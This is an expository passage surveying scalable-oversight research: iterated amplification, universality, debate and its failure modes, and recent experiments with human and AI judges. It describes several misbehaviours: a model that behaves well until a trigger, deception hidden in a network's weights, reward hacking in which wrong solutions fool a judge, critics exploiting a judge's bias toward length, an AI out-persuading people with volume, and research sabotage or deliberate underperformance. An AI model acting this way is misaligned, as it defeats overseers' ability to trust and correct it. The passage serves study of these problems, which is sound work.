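The model $M_{n+1}$ is trained to imitate $H(q; M_n)$. If every imitation were perfect, $M_n$ would give the same answers as $\mathrm{HCH}_n$. Each round of training adds a level to the tree, so with two subquestions per question, a hundred rounds would approximate a tree with about $2^{100}$ people on its lowest level.

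Christiano thinks that training a model directly on HCH's judgement of its answers would be much more likely to lead to good actions, but nobody can run HCH to obtain those judgements. Engineers can train only on the judgement of a person working with the current assistant.

For the final model to match HCH, several things have to hold in every round:

- The person can divide each question into parts and combine the answers, even for odd questions that would arise only deep in the tree.
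- Nothing she reads makes her behave badly. Otherwise a persuasive wrong answer could travel all the way to the top.
- The new model answers as the person and her assistant would have, including on questions unlike those in its training.
- Errors from one round don't grow in the next.

The last condition is hard to meet because the number of questions grows quickly with each level of the tree. Suppose each question has three subquestions, the tree goes four levels below the first question, and each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong.

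| Levels below the first question | Answers in the tree | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 4 | 4% |
| 2 | 13 | 12% |
| 3 | 40 | 33% |
| 4 | 121 | 70% |

A single error doesn't always make the final answer wrong, since the person combining three replies may notice that one is absurd. But any sizeable tree needs some way to catch errors. If three copies answered each question and the majority won, the error rate per question would fall from 1% to about 0.03%, and the chance of an error anywhere in the tree would fall from 70% to about 3.5%, with three times as much work.

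Voting works only if the copies make different mistakes. If the daughter believes that sleeping tablets are safe for older people, all three copies will believe it, and the vote will be unanimous.

### Ascription universality

The person in this process also has to judge the work of a model that may know things she doesn't. Whether she can do so safely depends on whether she and her assistants together know everything the model knows. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) tries to define this condition, which he calls ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answering system $A$ has it if $A$ is at least as well informed as any computation $C$ it has to judge.

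The definition needs a way to assign beliefs to both $A$ and $C$. For $A$, Christiano asks it questions and takes the answers as its beliefs. This doesn't work for $C$, which may not answer questions, or may answer them dishonestly, so he allows any reasonable method of inferring beliefs from its behaviour. We can infer from a chess program's moves that it counts one position as lost for white. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113327, and would have output 0 had that number been composite, we can say it knows that 113327 is prime. But the method must not work out the answers itself. A program that answers "yes" to everything doesn't know Fermat's last theorem, even though it answers correctly when asked whether the theorem is true.

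A commenter objected that nobody can infer beliefs from outputs alone, for much the same reason that they can't infer preferences from behaviour alone. Christiano's definition doesn't require choosing the right inference, because $A$ must compete with the beliefs that every reasonable method would assign. Silly extra beliefs don't make this harder, because they contain no real information to compete with. But he admits that he has no precise account of "reasonable".

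Comparing the two sets of beliefs is also awkward. We can't require $A$ to be more accurate about everything, because even learning something true can make some estimates worse. The daughter hears, correctly, that her mother slept well, so she lowers her estimate of the risk of a fall, and her mother falls that afternoon. Christiano therefore defines dominance in terms of trust. Let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for our own expectations, $\mathbb{E}^1$ for those of $A$ and $\mathbb{E}^2$ for those of $C$. Then $\mathbb{E}^1$ dominates $\mathbb{E}^2$ if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs,

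$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big]$$

Suppose $X$ is the number of times the mother will fall this year. If we learn that $A$ expects three falls and $C$ expects one, we still expect three. Nothing else we learn about their beliefs changes this, so in our view $A$ has taken into account anything useful $C$ knows.

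No fixed system could dominate every computation, because there is always a more sophisticated one. Christiano therefore lets $A$'s resources grow with the complexity of $C$, and hopes that $A$ needs only slightly more resources than $C$. In practice, $A$ might also be able to inspect $C$, for example by sharing the internal activations of the network it is judging.

### Why dominance depends on who is judging

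This is trust from our own point of view, and we might have wanted $A$ to actually be better informed. Christiano thinks that is unattainable, since a foolish computation can always be right by luck. He also thinks trust is enough. If $C$ designs a computer with a hidden flaw that would let an attacker take it over, dominance means that we don't expect $A$ to be fooled. We worry about AI because we have reasons to expect trouble, so a method that removed those reasons would address the worry, although something bad could still happen.

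The condition is stricter than it sounds, because we must keep our trust whatever simple fact we might learn about the two sets of beliefs. But it has the same weakness as the bounded-reasoning standard. A tree of learned colleagues would not have saved the patients of the physician of 1840, even if he had trusted it completely.

It also makes universality relative to the people judging. $A$ has to know everything they know, or they would sometimes trust themselves over it. Christiano might consider a system universal if he were the human judge in it, but not if Alice were, unless he believed that she knew everything he did. Likewise, a company's engineers might rightly conclude, by their own standards, that their system serves its users well, while the users disagree.

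### How a tree of people could catch up with a program

Most of Christiano's examples involve a program that searches for a rule $f$ that predicted past answers well, then applies $f$ to new questions. We have reason to trust $f$, so HCH must be able to learn whatever $f$ implies.

In the simplest example, $f$ makes deductions from axioms such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". People in the tree can test this axiom against the records the program used. Suppose Bob's eyes twitched in 8 of his 10 recorded lies and 2 of his 10 recorded true statements. An axiom that his eyes twitch 80% of the time when he lies and 20% when he doesn't makes these records about 47 times as likely as the assumption that they twitch half the time regardless. Someone who gave the axiom a 10% chance before seeing the records should then give it 84%. People in the tree can then follow the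 same deductions as $f$ and reach the same conclusions.

A harder example is a rule that simulates a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains the fact that Alice is annoyed only implicitly, in the positions of atoms. To learn that fact, the tree needs what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, which links patterns of atoms to things like smiles and voices. It could search for such links and keep those that best explain what people already know about Alice and Bob. He hopes this search isn't much harder than the one that found the physics.

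Christiano worries most about reasoning that works for no reason anyone understands. His example is a program that forecasts the stock market by choosing a large table of numbers to satisfy certain constraints. The numbers may correspond to real facts about the world, but an explanation of why the method works could be much longer than the method itself, or might not exist. People would have to infer from the method's track record what the numbers mean and whether to trust them. Christiano thinks a sufficiently sophisticated reasoner could probably make these inferences, but he calls this discussion speculative.

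### What an overseer gains

Suppose a universal overseer rewards a writing system for each story it produces, and the system copies a passage from an obscure novel. Ordinary reviewers can't search every book, so they would praise the story. The system's computation reflects where the passage came from, so the overseer knows the source and can mark the story down.

The general argument is short. Let $U(a)$ be the true value of an action, and let the overseer give it the reward

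$$r(a) = \mathbb{E}^1[U(a)]$$

If the system picks $a_1$ over $a_2$ because $a_1$ gets the higher reward, the overseer expects $a_1$ to be better. We trust the overseer's expectations over the system's, so we expect $a_1$ to be better too. This would remove much of the difficulty with inaccessible information.

The argument covers only situations where the overseer is watching. A system might learn to behave well until it sees the solution to some famous unsolved factoring problem, and then to behave badly. During training, the system may not yet believe in any sense that it will misbehave. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, described a related gap. A search for ways to deceive people might take place during training and leave only its results in the network's weights, where no reasonable method would read them as beliefs. The overseer would therefore have to be universal with respect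 to the whole training process as well as the finished system.

### Whether insight can be split into parts

Nobody has shown that HCH is universal, and some doubt that it could be. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* considers the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often reached new results in flashes that he couldn't explain. In one story, he heard a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to $n$, where $n$ is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house $x$ add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction that solved all problems of this kind.

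The condition reduces to $x^2 = n(n+1)/2$, and for $n = 288$ houses the answer is $x = 204$. This is easy to check, and a tree of people could even find it by trying every street length from 50 to 500. According to the post, people reasoning in words can verify such results but probably couldn't reproduce the intuitions that led to the continued fraction. A universal HCH would have to match a theorem-proving program that had those intuitions.

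According to a reply in the same discussion, Ramanujan's thinking wasn't wholly different from that of other great mathematicians, so whoever can imitate today's Fields medallists should be able to imitate him. This leaves open whether people with an hour each can imitate a Fields medallist. Another commenter suggested that HCH could instead study the program, work out why it succeeds and then reason in the same way, but doubted that the effort of understanding a program grows only in proportion to its size. For a program that takes a million steps, the tree needs ten million steps if understanding takes ten times as many, but a trillion if the effort grows with the square. A more modest scheme would reject any computation that it can't understand within its budget, and would lose some real insights as a result.

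Wentworth makes a broader objection, in a post he describes as intentionally one-sided. He compares HCH to an infinite bureaucracy and argues that real organizations are bad at dividing intellectual work. For example, a business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants usually write a worse contract than an owner who is an expert in law. People haven't solved this problem, despite having had centuries and strong incentives to do so. He accepts that some problems divide well, as assembly lines show, but argues that a scheme that relies on division needs nearly all of its subproblems to divide.

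The mother's sleeping tablet shows how this can go wrong. One copy finds that the tablet would help her sleep, and another finds that she can usually get to the bathroom safely at night. Both may be right, but the danger comes from walking to the bathroom after taking the tablet, which neither copy was asked about. An engineer who replied to Wentworth described the same problem at work. The best way to fix a laser problem was sometimes to change an algorithm, so somebody had to understand both.

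Shah answered that copies of one system, unlike employees, have the same aims and no office politics, and that engineers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to all of them. Wentworth accepted the point about cooperation but thought researchers should be testing it on people now if the case for HCH rests on it. Wei Dai added that in economists' models, most of the waste in organizations comes from conflicting interests, which copies wouldn't have. Wentworth replied that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in startups of about twenty people who shared a goal.

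He also expects a huge tree to select for persuasive messages. If one copy in a million writes a message saying that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something, and other copies find it compelling, the message will move up the tree whether or not it is true. Christiano proposed that the tree check its own transcripts for such messages three times and take a majority vote, but a message that fools one copy is likely to fool the others.

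### Experiments with people and with language models

In the late 2010s the research organization Ought tested whether people could divide up hard problems. In one experiment, participants worked on programming puzzles in relay, each spending a few minutes before leaving notes in a shared document for the next person. A participant told Wentworth that people spent most of their time catching up and repeated each other's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. Shah had predicted that one of the puzzles would take more than fifty times as long this way, or over 250 hours of work, which is 1,500 people at ten minutes each. The result is fair evidence that a chain of strangers works badly when each has very little time, but weaker evidence about copies that share a practised method. Shah also recalled that Ought had deliberately chosen hard cases.

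Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the training process in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018). They used five algorithmic tasks, with a simple program in place of the person. In one task, a rule sends each of 64 numbers to another, and the model has to say where a number ends up after the rule is applied many times. The program splits a question about forty applications into one about the first twenty and another about the next twenty. The model learned all five tasks without the correct answers to the full questions, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model that was given them. The researchers had chosen how to divide the questions, so the experiment showed that repeated training can work when a good way to divide them is known.

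By 2025 language models could complete tasks divided into far more steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg. With 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small language model chose a single move, and the system sampled further calls until one move was ahead by a set number of votes. The system made no mistakes. Without voting, an error rate of even one in a thousand calls would have made the chance of this practically zero. This is strong evidence that voting can control errors in a large tree, but every step had one correct answer, and the researchers supplied the strategy.

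*Recursive Language Models*, by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), lets the model decide how to divide the task. The model writes code to cut up a long text and calls language models on the pieces. One test asked for all the pairs of entries in a long list that met some condition. The measure was F1, which combines the share of correct pairs that a system finds with the share of its reported pairs that are correct. GPT-5 scored below 0.1% alone and 58% with this method. Searching a list is far easier to divide than designing a laser or a care plan, so Wentworth's objection still stands for the work he had in mind. Neither experiment tested whether the result served anyone's considered judgement.

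### Limits on what each person sees

If a person reads whatever a powerful system writes, they could be misled or manipulated. Christiano doesn't expect HCH to be universal if each person can receive arbitrarily complex messages, because some of those messages would probably make people behave badly. He would restrict each person to a set of inputs small enough that they respond reasonably to all of them.

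He recognizes that this also removes knowledge. A nurse who has known the mother for a year may see from her whole manner that something is wrong, but may be unable to answer correctly if given one sentence at a time. By Christiano's definition, such a tree can't be universal from our point of view, because we have knowledge that it lacks. He suggests judging it from a point of view that lacks the same knowledge, and admits that we would then need a way to tell whether that point of view is good enough.

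A commenter asked Christiano why anyone should trust a worse view than their own. He replied that it would still be good news if someone who knew little chemistry expected a system to turn out well. Such a system might cause a disaster that a chemist could foresee, but he thought that overall we should not expect a safety problem. This reply is more convincing for a system that books carers than for one that combines medicines. Christiano sees the difficulty as a sign that his definition needs to be replaced.

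### Whether a tree can correct its own reasoning

Demski wants a method that adopts any improvement people can describe, and he argues that HCH falls short of this. If we noticed a systematic flaw in how HCH reasons, he says, we would have no systematic way to correct it. A reader replied that HCH can correct such flaws if each person has long enough to think, the tree is deep enough and ordinary language can express what is needed, because the people in the tree can ask how they ought to reason and then reason that way.

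The reply works for flaws that somebody in the tree would think to look for. If the daughter tends to forget how rare a disease is when she reads a test result, one of her copies may wonder how to interpret tests and pass a better rule to the others. But if it never occurs to her to question her method, extra levels only add more copies with the same blind spot. An outsider could tell her about the flaw, and engineers could start again with a better-informed person. That would correct the flaw, but the correction comes from outside HCH and replaces one tree with another. Demski acknowledges that iterated amplification can train a model on questions about values and about how to learn values, so it receives some feedback at every level.

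### Learning the prior

Some blind spots come from missing data, as the physician's partly did. HCH divides questions among people who each read very little, while a neural network can learn from millions of records. Systems that use those records will outcompete systems that ignore them.

In principle, as a reader of Demski's proposal pointed out, the tree could handle the data by itself. For each claim, people would decide how plausible it was beforehand and then check how well it predicted every record. With a million records and a thousand questions, that is a billion checks. Christiano's proposal, called learning the prior, does the learning once and reuses the result. It looks for a set of background notes $z$, written in terms people can assess, that maximizes

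$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the notes before seeing the data, and the other term measures how well people who accept the notes would predict each recorded outcome $y_i$ from the circumstances $x_i$. Engineers then train a model to make the predictions people would make about new cases if they had the notes.

The advantage over ordinary training appears when new cases differ from the old ones. Suppose hospital records show that patients with rails on their beds fall more often. A network trained on the records alone might conclude that rails cause falls and advise the family against them. People would find it more plausible that nurses fit rails for the patients most likely to fall. Both explanations fit the hospital data, but they lead to different advice for the mother's bedroom.

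A search for the notes that score best could still find notes that merely sound plausible, for the same reason that policies exploit reward models. The notes might also be too long for anyone to read. A second model would then have to hold them and answer questions about them, and people would need amplification or debate to judge its answers.

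## Debate and the limits of the human judge

People can sometimes judge a document too long for them to read if someone with a strong reason to find its faults has read it first. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on this principle. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever helps one debater hurts the other. After training, a system can answer without a debate.

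"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, answer the question of where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge's preferred answer may change with each statement, so the debate should continue, even if the judge feels sure, until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and gives up.

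Debate implies that the right answer is the one a human judge would reach after hearing the best case on both sides. This is a form of the bounded-reasoning standard in which the judge's help comes from an opposing debater. Whether debate meets this standard depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question, and the answer may differ across settings.

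Irving and colleagues first tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest debater and a liar each claimed a digit and took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not fake. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time. When the liar didn't have to commit to one digit in advance, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time, so requiring that commitment accounted for much of the benefit.

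### How a weak judge can settle hard questions

Computer scientists put a problem in the class NP if a yes answer always has a proof that is quick to check, even if the proof takes very long to find. Fitting forty carers' shifts into one timetable is like this, since anyone can check a finished timetable. Similarly, a judge who hears a single argument can settle a question if somebody can find an argument for the right answer that she can check.

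PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. It includes deciding who would win from a given position in Go if the number of moves is limited. Researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues show that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE.

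The extra power comes from the replies. Let $H$ be the judge's verdict on question $q$, with 1 for yes. If Alice makes one statement $x$ and Bob makes one reply $y$, perfect play produces a yes exactly when

$$\exists x\ \forall y:\quad H(q, x, y) = 1$$

Alice wins the debate if there is a statement she can make that convinces the judge for every reply Bob could give. The judge hears only one reply, but if Bob always picks the best one, his failure shows that all the others would have failed too. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every", and a long enough series of them can express any problem in PSPACE. Similarly, a novice at Go can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score once two strong players have finished the game.

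Suppose an assistant, Alice, takes 1,024 steps to calculate the cost of ten years of care. Each step is small enough for the daughter to check. Alice's total is wrong because step 700 is wrong, and the opposing assistant, Bob, knows this. Alice has to state her running total after step 512. Bob accepts it and says the mistake is in the second half. Alice then gives her total after step 768, and Bob says the mistake comes before it. Each exchange halves the number of steps in dispute, so after ten exchanges only step 700 is left. The daughter checks that step, finds the mistake, and Bob wins. If all of Alice's steps had been right, the daughter would have found no mistake in whichever step was left.

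A debate follows only one branch of an argument, so the judge relies on the debaters to choose the one that matters. HCH, the imagined tree of people who consult copies of themselves, would examine every branch.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob wins in ten halvings only because he knows where the mistake is. The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always know where it is.

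In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe testing debate on physics problems, with people in all the roles. At first, dishonest debaters won by being vague or by changing what they claimed to have meant. The researchers dealt with this through cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier saved copy of the opponent that doesn't know what was said afterward. But they found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

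If Bob knows only that Alice's total is too high, he has to guess at every halving. He reaches the false step once in 1,024 attempts, so the daughter finds a correct step and sides with Alice 99.9% of the time. She could check more steps at random, but she would need to check 512 of them for an even chance of finding the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. A quick test proves that it is a product of smaller numbers, but nobody has found them. A liar can claim that it has no factors by arguing that there are none below some number $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but repeatedly identifying the false one as the ranges shrink would amount to factoring the number.

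In this case the judge might notice that the liar has chosen an oddly difficult proof, but in the physics debates she had no such clue. Barnes and Christiano describe a general recipe for building these arguments. The liar picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar then argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, and defends the subclaim with a further subclaim chosen the same way. After many rounds, the liar either is defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

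Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can then say, as the honest Bob did, that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge sees two debaters disagree about how likely a complicated argument is to contain a flaw, and any step she checks will almost certainly be correct whether or not the argument has one.

Debate can meet only a weaker standard, because the judge hears only the best case that the debaters can find and break into steps. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. They conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't overturn it.

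### Two ways to repair the game

The mathematicians and computer scientists who tried to repair debate started from those two kinds of argument.

Doubly-efficient debate, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, covers arguments that are small enough to search. Each debater must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then always win with a realistic amount of computing. In the care-cost example, Alice would have to set out all 1,024 steps at the start. Bob could search them and point out step 700, and the daughter would still check only one step.

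The drawback is the length of the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) compares writing it out to asking a programmer to document how and why every part of a program works before anyone reviews it. The debaters could not write out an argument with a billion steps, although if Bob knew where the mistake was, he could narrow the argument down to it in only thirty exchanges by repeated halving.

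Their own protocol still splits claims but gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how far off he was and whether she got the direction right. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

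Suppose Alice splits a false claim into eight subclaims that all have to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 7/8 chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that his figure is too low, she gains 1/8 when the subclaim is true and loses 7/8 when it is false. On average she gains

$$\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{1}{8} - \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot\tfrac{7}{8} = 0$$

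She can't benefit from a flaw that she can't locate either. Bob's overall estimate that one of the eight is false correctly implies that her claim fails.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about Alice's average payoff $V$. The first concerns an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim correctly and whose argument is stable, a condition explained below. On nearly all questions, whatever Bob does,

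$$\mathbb{E}[V] \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

where $d$ is the depth of the splitting and $\rho$ measures how unstable the argument is. The second concerns any Alice, honest or not. Some Bob with somewhat more computing power than she has can hold her to

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ can be made smaller by giving Bob more computing power. An Alice who is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one with a stable argument.

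An argument is stable if small errors in its parts cause only small errors in its conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. These favourable studies remain a majority unless at least a quarter of them are wrong. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority verdict is wrong is at most 4%, even if the errors are correlated, so $\rho$ is 4. For an argument whose parts must all hold, with the same 1% chance of error in each part, the limit is 8% for eight parts and 100% for a hundred.

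Whether the protocol saves any work also depends on stability. In the care-cost example, each halving produces two subclaims that both have to hold, so $\rho$ is 2 and $d$ is 10. An honest Alice is then guaranteed only 1/2,048. For this guarantee to be useful, $\eta$ must be smaller than that, and the limit on Bob's work grows with $1/\eta^2$, which is more than four million. Writing out the 1,024 steps would take far less work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim a saving only for very stable arguments.

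The protocol does not try to distinguish an obfuscated argument from a true but fragile one, so both lose. People therefore miss some true answers but accept few false ones, which is the safer kind of error. Nobody has measured how stable the arguments behind important decisions are, so the number of true answers people would miss is unknown. The theorem also assumes that human judgement is right wherever the debate ends, and that training finds the best strategies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in an earlier version of the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

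### Debate against a single adviser

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer the researchers assign. Usually, half of the assigned answers are wrong. Consultancy resembles ordinary training on human approval, where a system argues for its answer and nobody argues back.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models as judges scored 76%, compared with 48% without help. These results helped make debate a serious research programme, but the debaters could quote a text the judges had never seen, so the judges gained facts as well as arguments. Later that year Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks,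 with language models as judges. Debate did better than consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. But on tasks where the debaters had no hidden text, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone.

Researchers have since tested debate on people who already hold views on the subject. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single copy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific subjects such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror-image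 molecules. They chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the subject.

| Human judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
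| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate clearly beat the single adviser among Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges, but its lead among the sceptics was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The adviser did badly because it could persuade people of falsehoods as well as truths. When it argued for the truth, 75% of people who had started out wrong ended up right, but when it argued for a falsehood, only 49% of people who had started out right stayed right. An adviser that never argued for falsehoods would have done much better, but the experiments are about advisers that can't be assumed to be honest.

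Carro and colleagues' result is harder to interpret because their debate group started well below 50% accuracy, which left more room to improve, and finished not far above chance. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, when the researchers grouped judges who had each decided alone and weighted their votes by confidence. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other before deciding added nothing.

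Developers can't pay people to judge millions of debates, so other AI systems would have to judge most of them. The evidence on AI judges is less encouraging. Carro and colleagues tested five leading models as judges without giving them any prior belief, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could have been due to chance. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, who found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

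### Training models to debate

In all these experiments the debaters were ordinary assistants that researchers had told to argue. Training them to win could make them more truthful, or just better at exploiting the judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model about as strong as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. They used the correct answers to measure progress but did not train on them. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost.

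Without the critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic, and a model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak probably matters more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

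Debate training worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's arguments. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they also kept the critic from explaining difficult points properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches the critic to exploit the judge by default. In a similar experiment with an easier set of problems, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

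### What a win shows

Researchers already knew the answers to the questions in these debates, such as whether a claim about a virus was true or what the solution to a mathematics problem was, so they could count how often the winner was right. A win on a new question of the same kind is then evidence that the winner is right, and its strength depends roughly on how often earlier winners were.

Suppose two assistants debate whether the mother should stay in her chair or take a daily walk. They can settle how many falls each plan would probably cause and may still disagree about whether an hour outdoors is worth one more fall every two years. No record will show which of them is right, and the only answer may be the view that the daughter, or better still the mother, would hold after thinking it over. Winning on this point shows that an argument convinced the judge.

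The daughter's verdict might still reflect her considered view, if she would reach the same one under other reasonable conditions. To test this, assistants could repeat the debate with the order of speakers reversed, with other debaters, or a week later. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because earlier experiments had shown that a judge can favour whoever speaks second. If the daughter's verdict changes with the order, the debate hasn't revealed a settled view. If it stays the same in every repetition, she probably has one, though it could still be a prejudice.

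Debates about values also fit the rules less well. A debater can win by refuting one point of the opponent's case, so a short debate can take the place of a long argument. But a decision about care usually means weighing many considerations, none of which decides it alone. The walk may be the best plan even though every objection to it is correct. Irving and colleagues describe a similar problem with conclusions that rest on many pieces of weak evidence. They suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it.

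They also accept that a person could believe debate works for telling a cat from a dog and still doubt that it works for moral questions. They ask whether people would let an argument move them away from a mistaken moral feeling. Rahman and colleagues' sceptics improved by seven percentage points after a debate, so argument can shift people on facts they have taken a side on. That result doesn't show whether the same holds for values, because no one could have scored answers about values as right or wrong.

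### Persuasion and equal opponents

A judge may also choose a side because it argued better, whether or not it is right. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with highly skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. Each persuader chatted by text with a member of the public about a British policy question. The debaters had chosen the questions and prepared for about eight hours, and they earned bonuses for doing well.

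The human debaters moved people's agreement 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to the volume of claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also seemed unable to notice inaccuracy, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had made things up. Most of the effect had faded when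 the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but a debate judge has to decide immediately.

Defenders of debate can reply that nobody was arguing back. In a debate between two equally able systems, each side's rhetoric should cancel the other's, leaving the judge to decide on the evidence. Irving and colleagues' comparison with Go relies on a similar idea, since a novice can learn something about a position from a game only if both players are strong.

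The reply is partly right, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a judge chooses by the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula and the influences on her choice are additive. The evidence favours the true answer by 1 unit, and a skilled speaker adds 3 units to whichever side it argues for.

| Situation | Total in favour of the truth | Chance that she picks the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for the false answer | 1 − 3 = −2 | 12% |
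| Two equal debaters | 1 + 3 − 3 = 1 | 73% |
| Two equal debaters, and she already leans 2 units towards the false answer | 1 + 3 − 3 − 2 = −1 | 27% |

If the speakers are equally skilled, their influence cancels out, but the judge's own errors remain. Whether debate reduces those errors seems to depend on the judge. When Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold a false general belief, a debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%.

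Debaters of equal ability aren't necessarily equally persuasive either. Kenton and colleagues used the same model for both roles, yet the critic won almost every time until they limited how much it could write. The critic only had to raise doubts, and it benefited from raising many because the judge favoured long answers. If AI persuasion comes mainly from volume, as Hackenburg and colleagues' evidence suggests, word limits are a sensible defence in debates with human judges too. They work less well when the truth takes longer to explain than the falsehood.

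### From a debate result to a claim about behaviour

Even if debate produced accurate verdicts, developers would need further evidence that the trained system is safe to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, set out what that evidence would be in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their sketch covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

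| What the developer has to show | What is still missing |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can be played | A way to rule out that the system is deliberately holding back |
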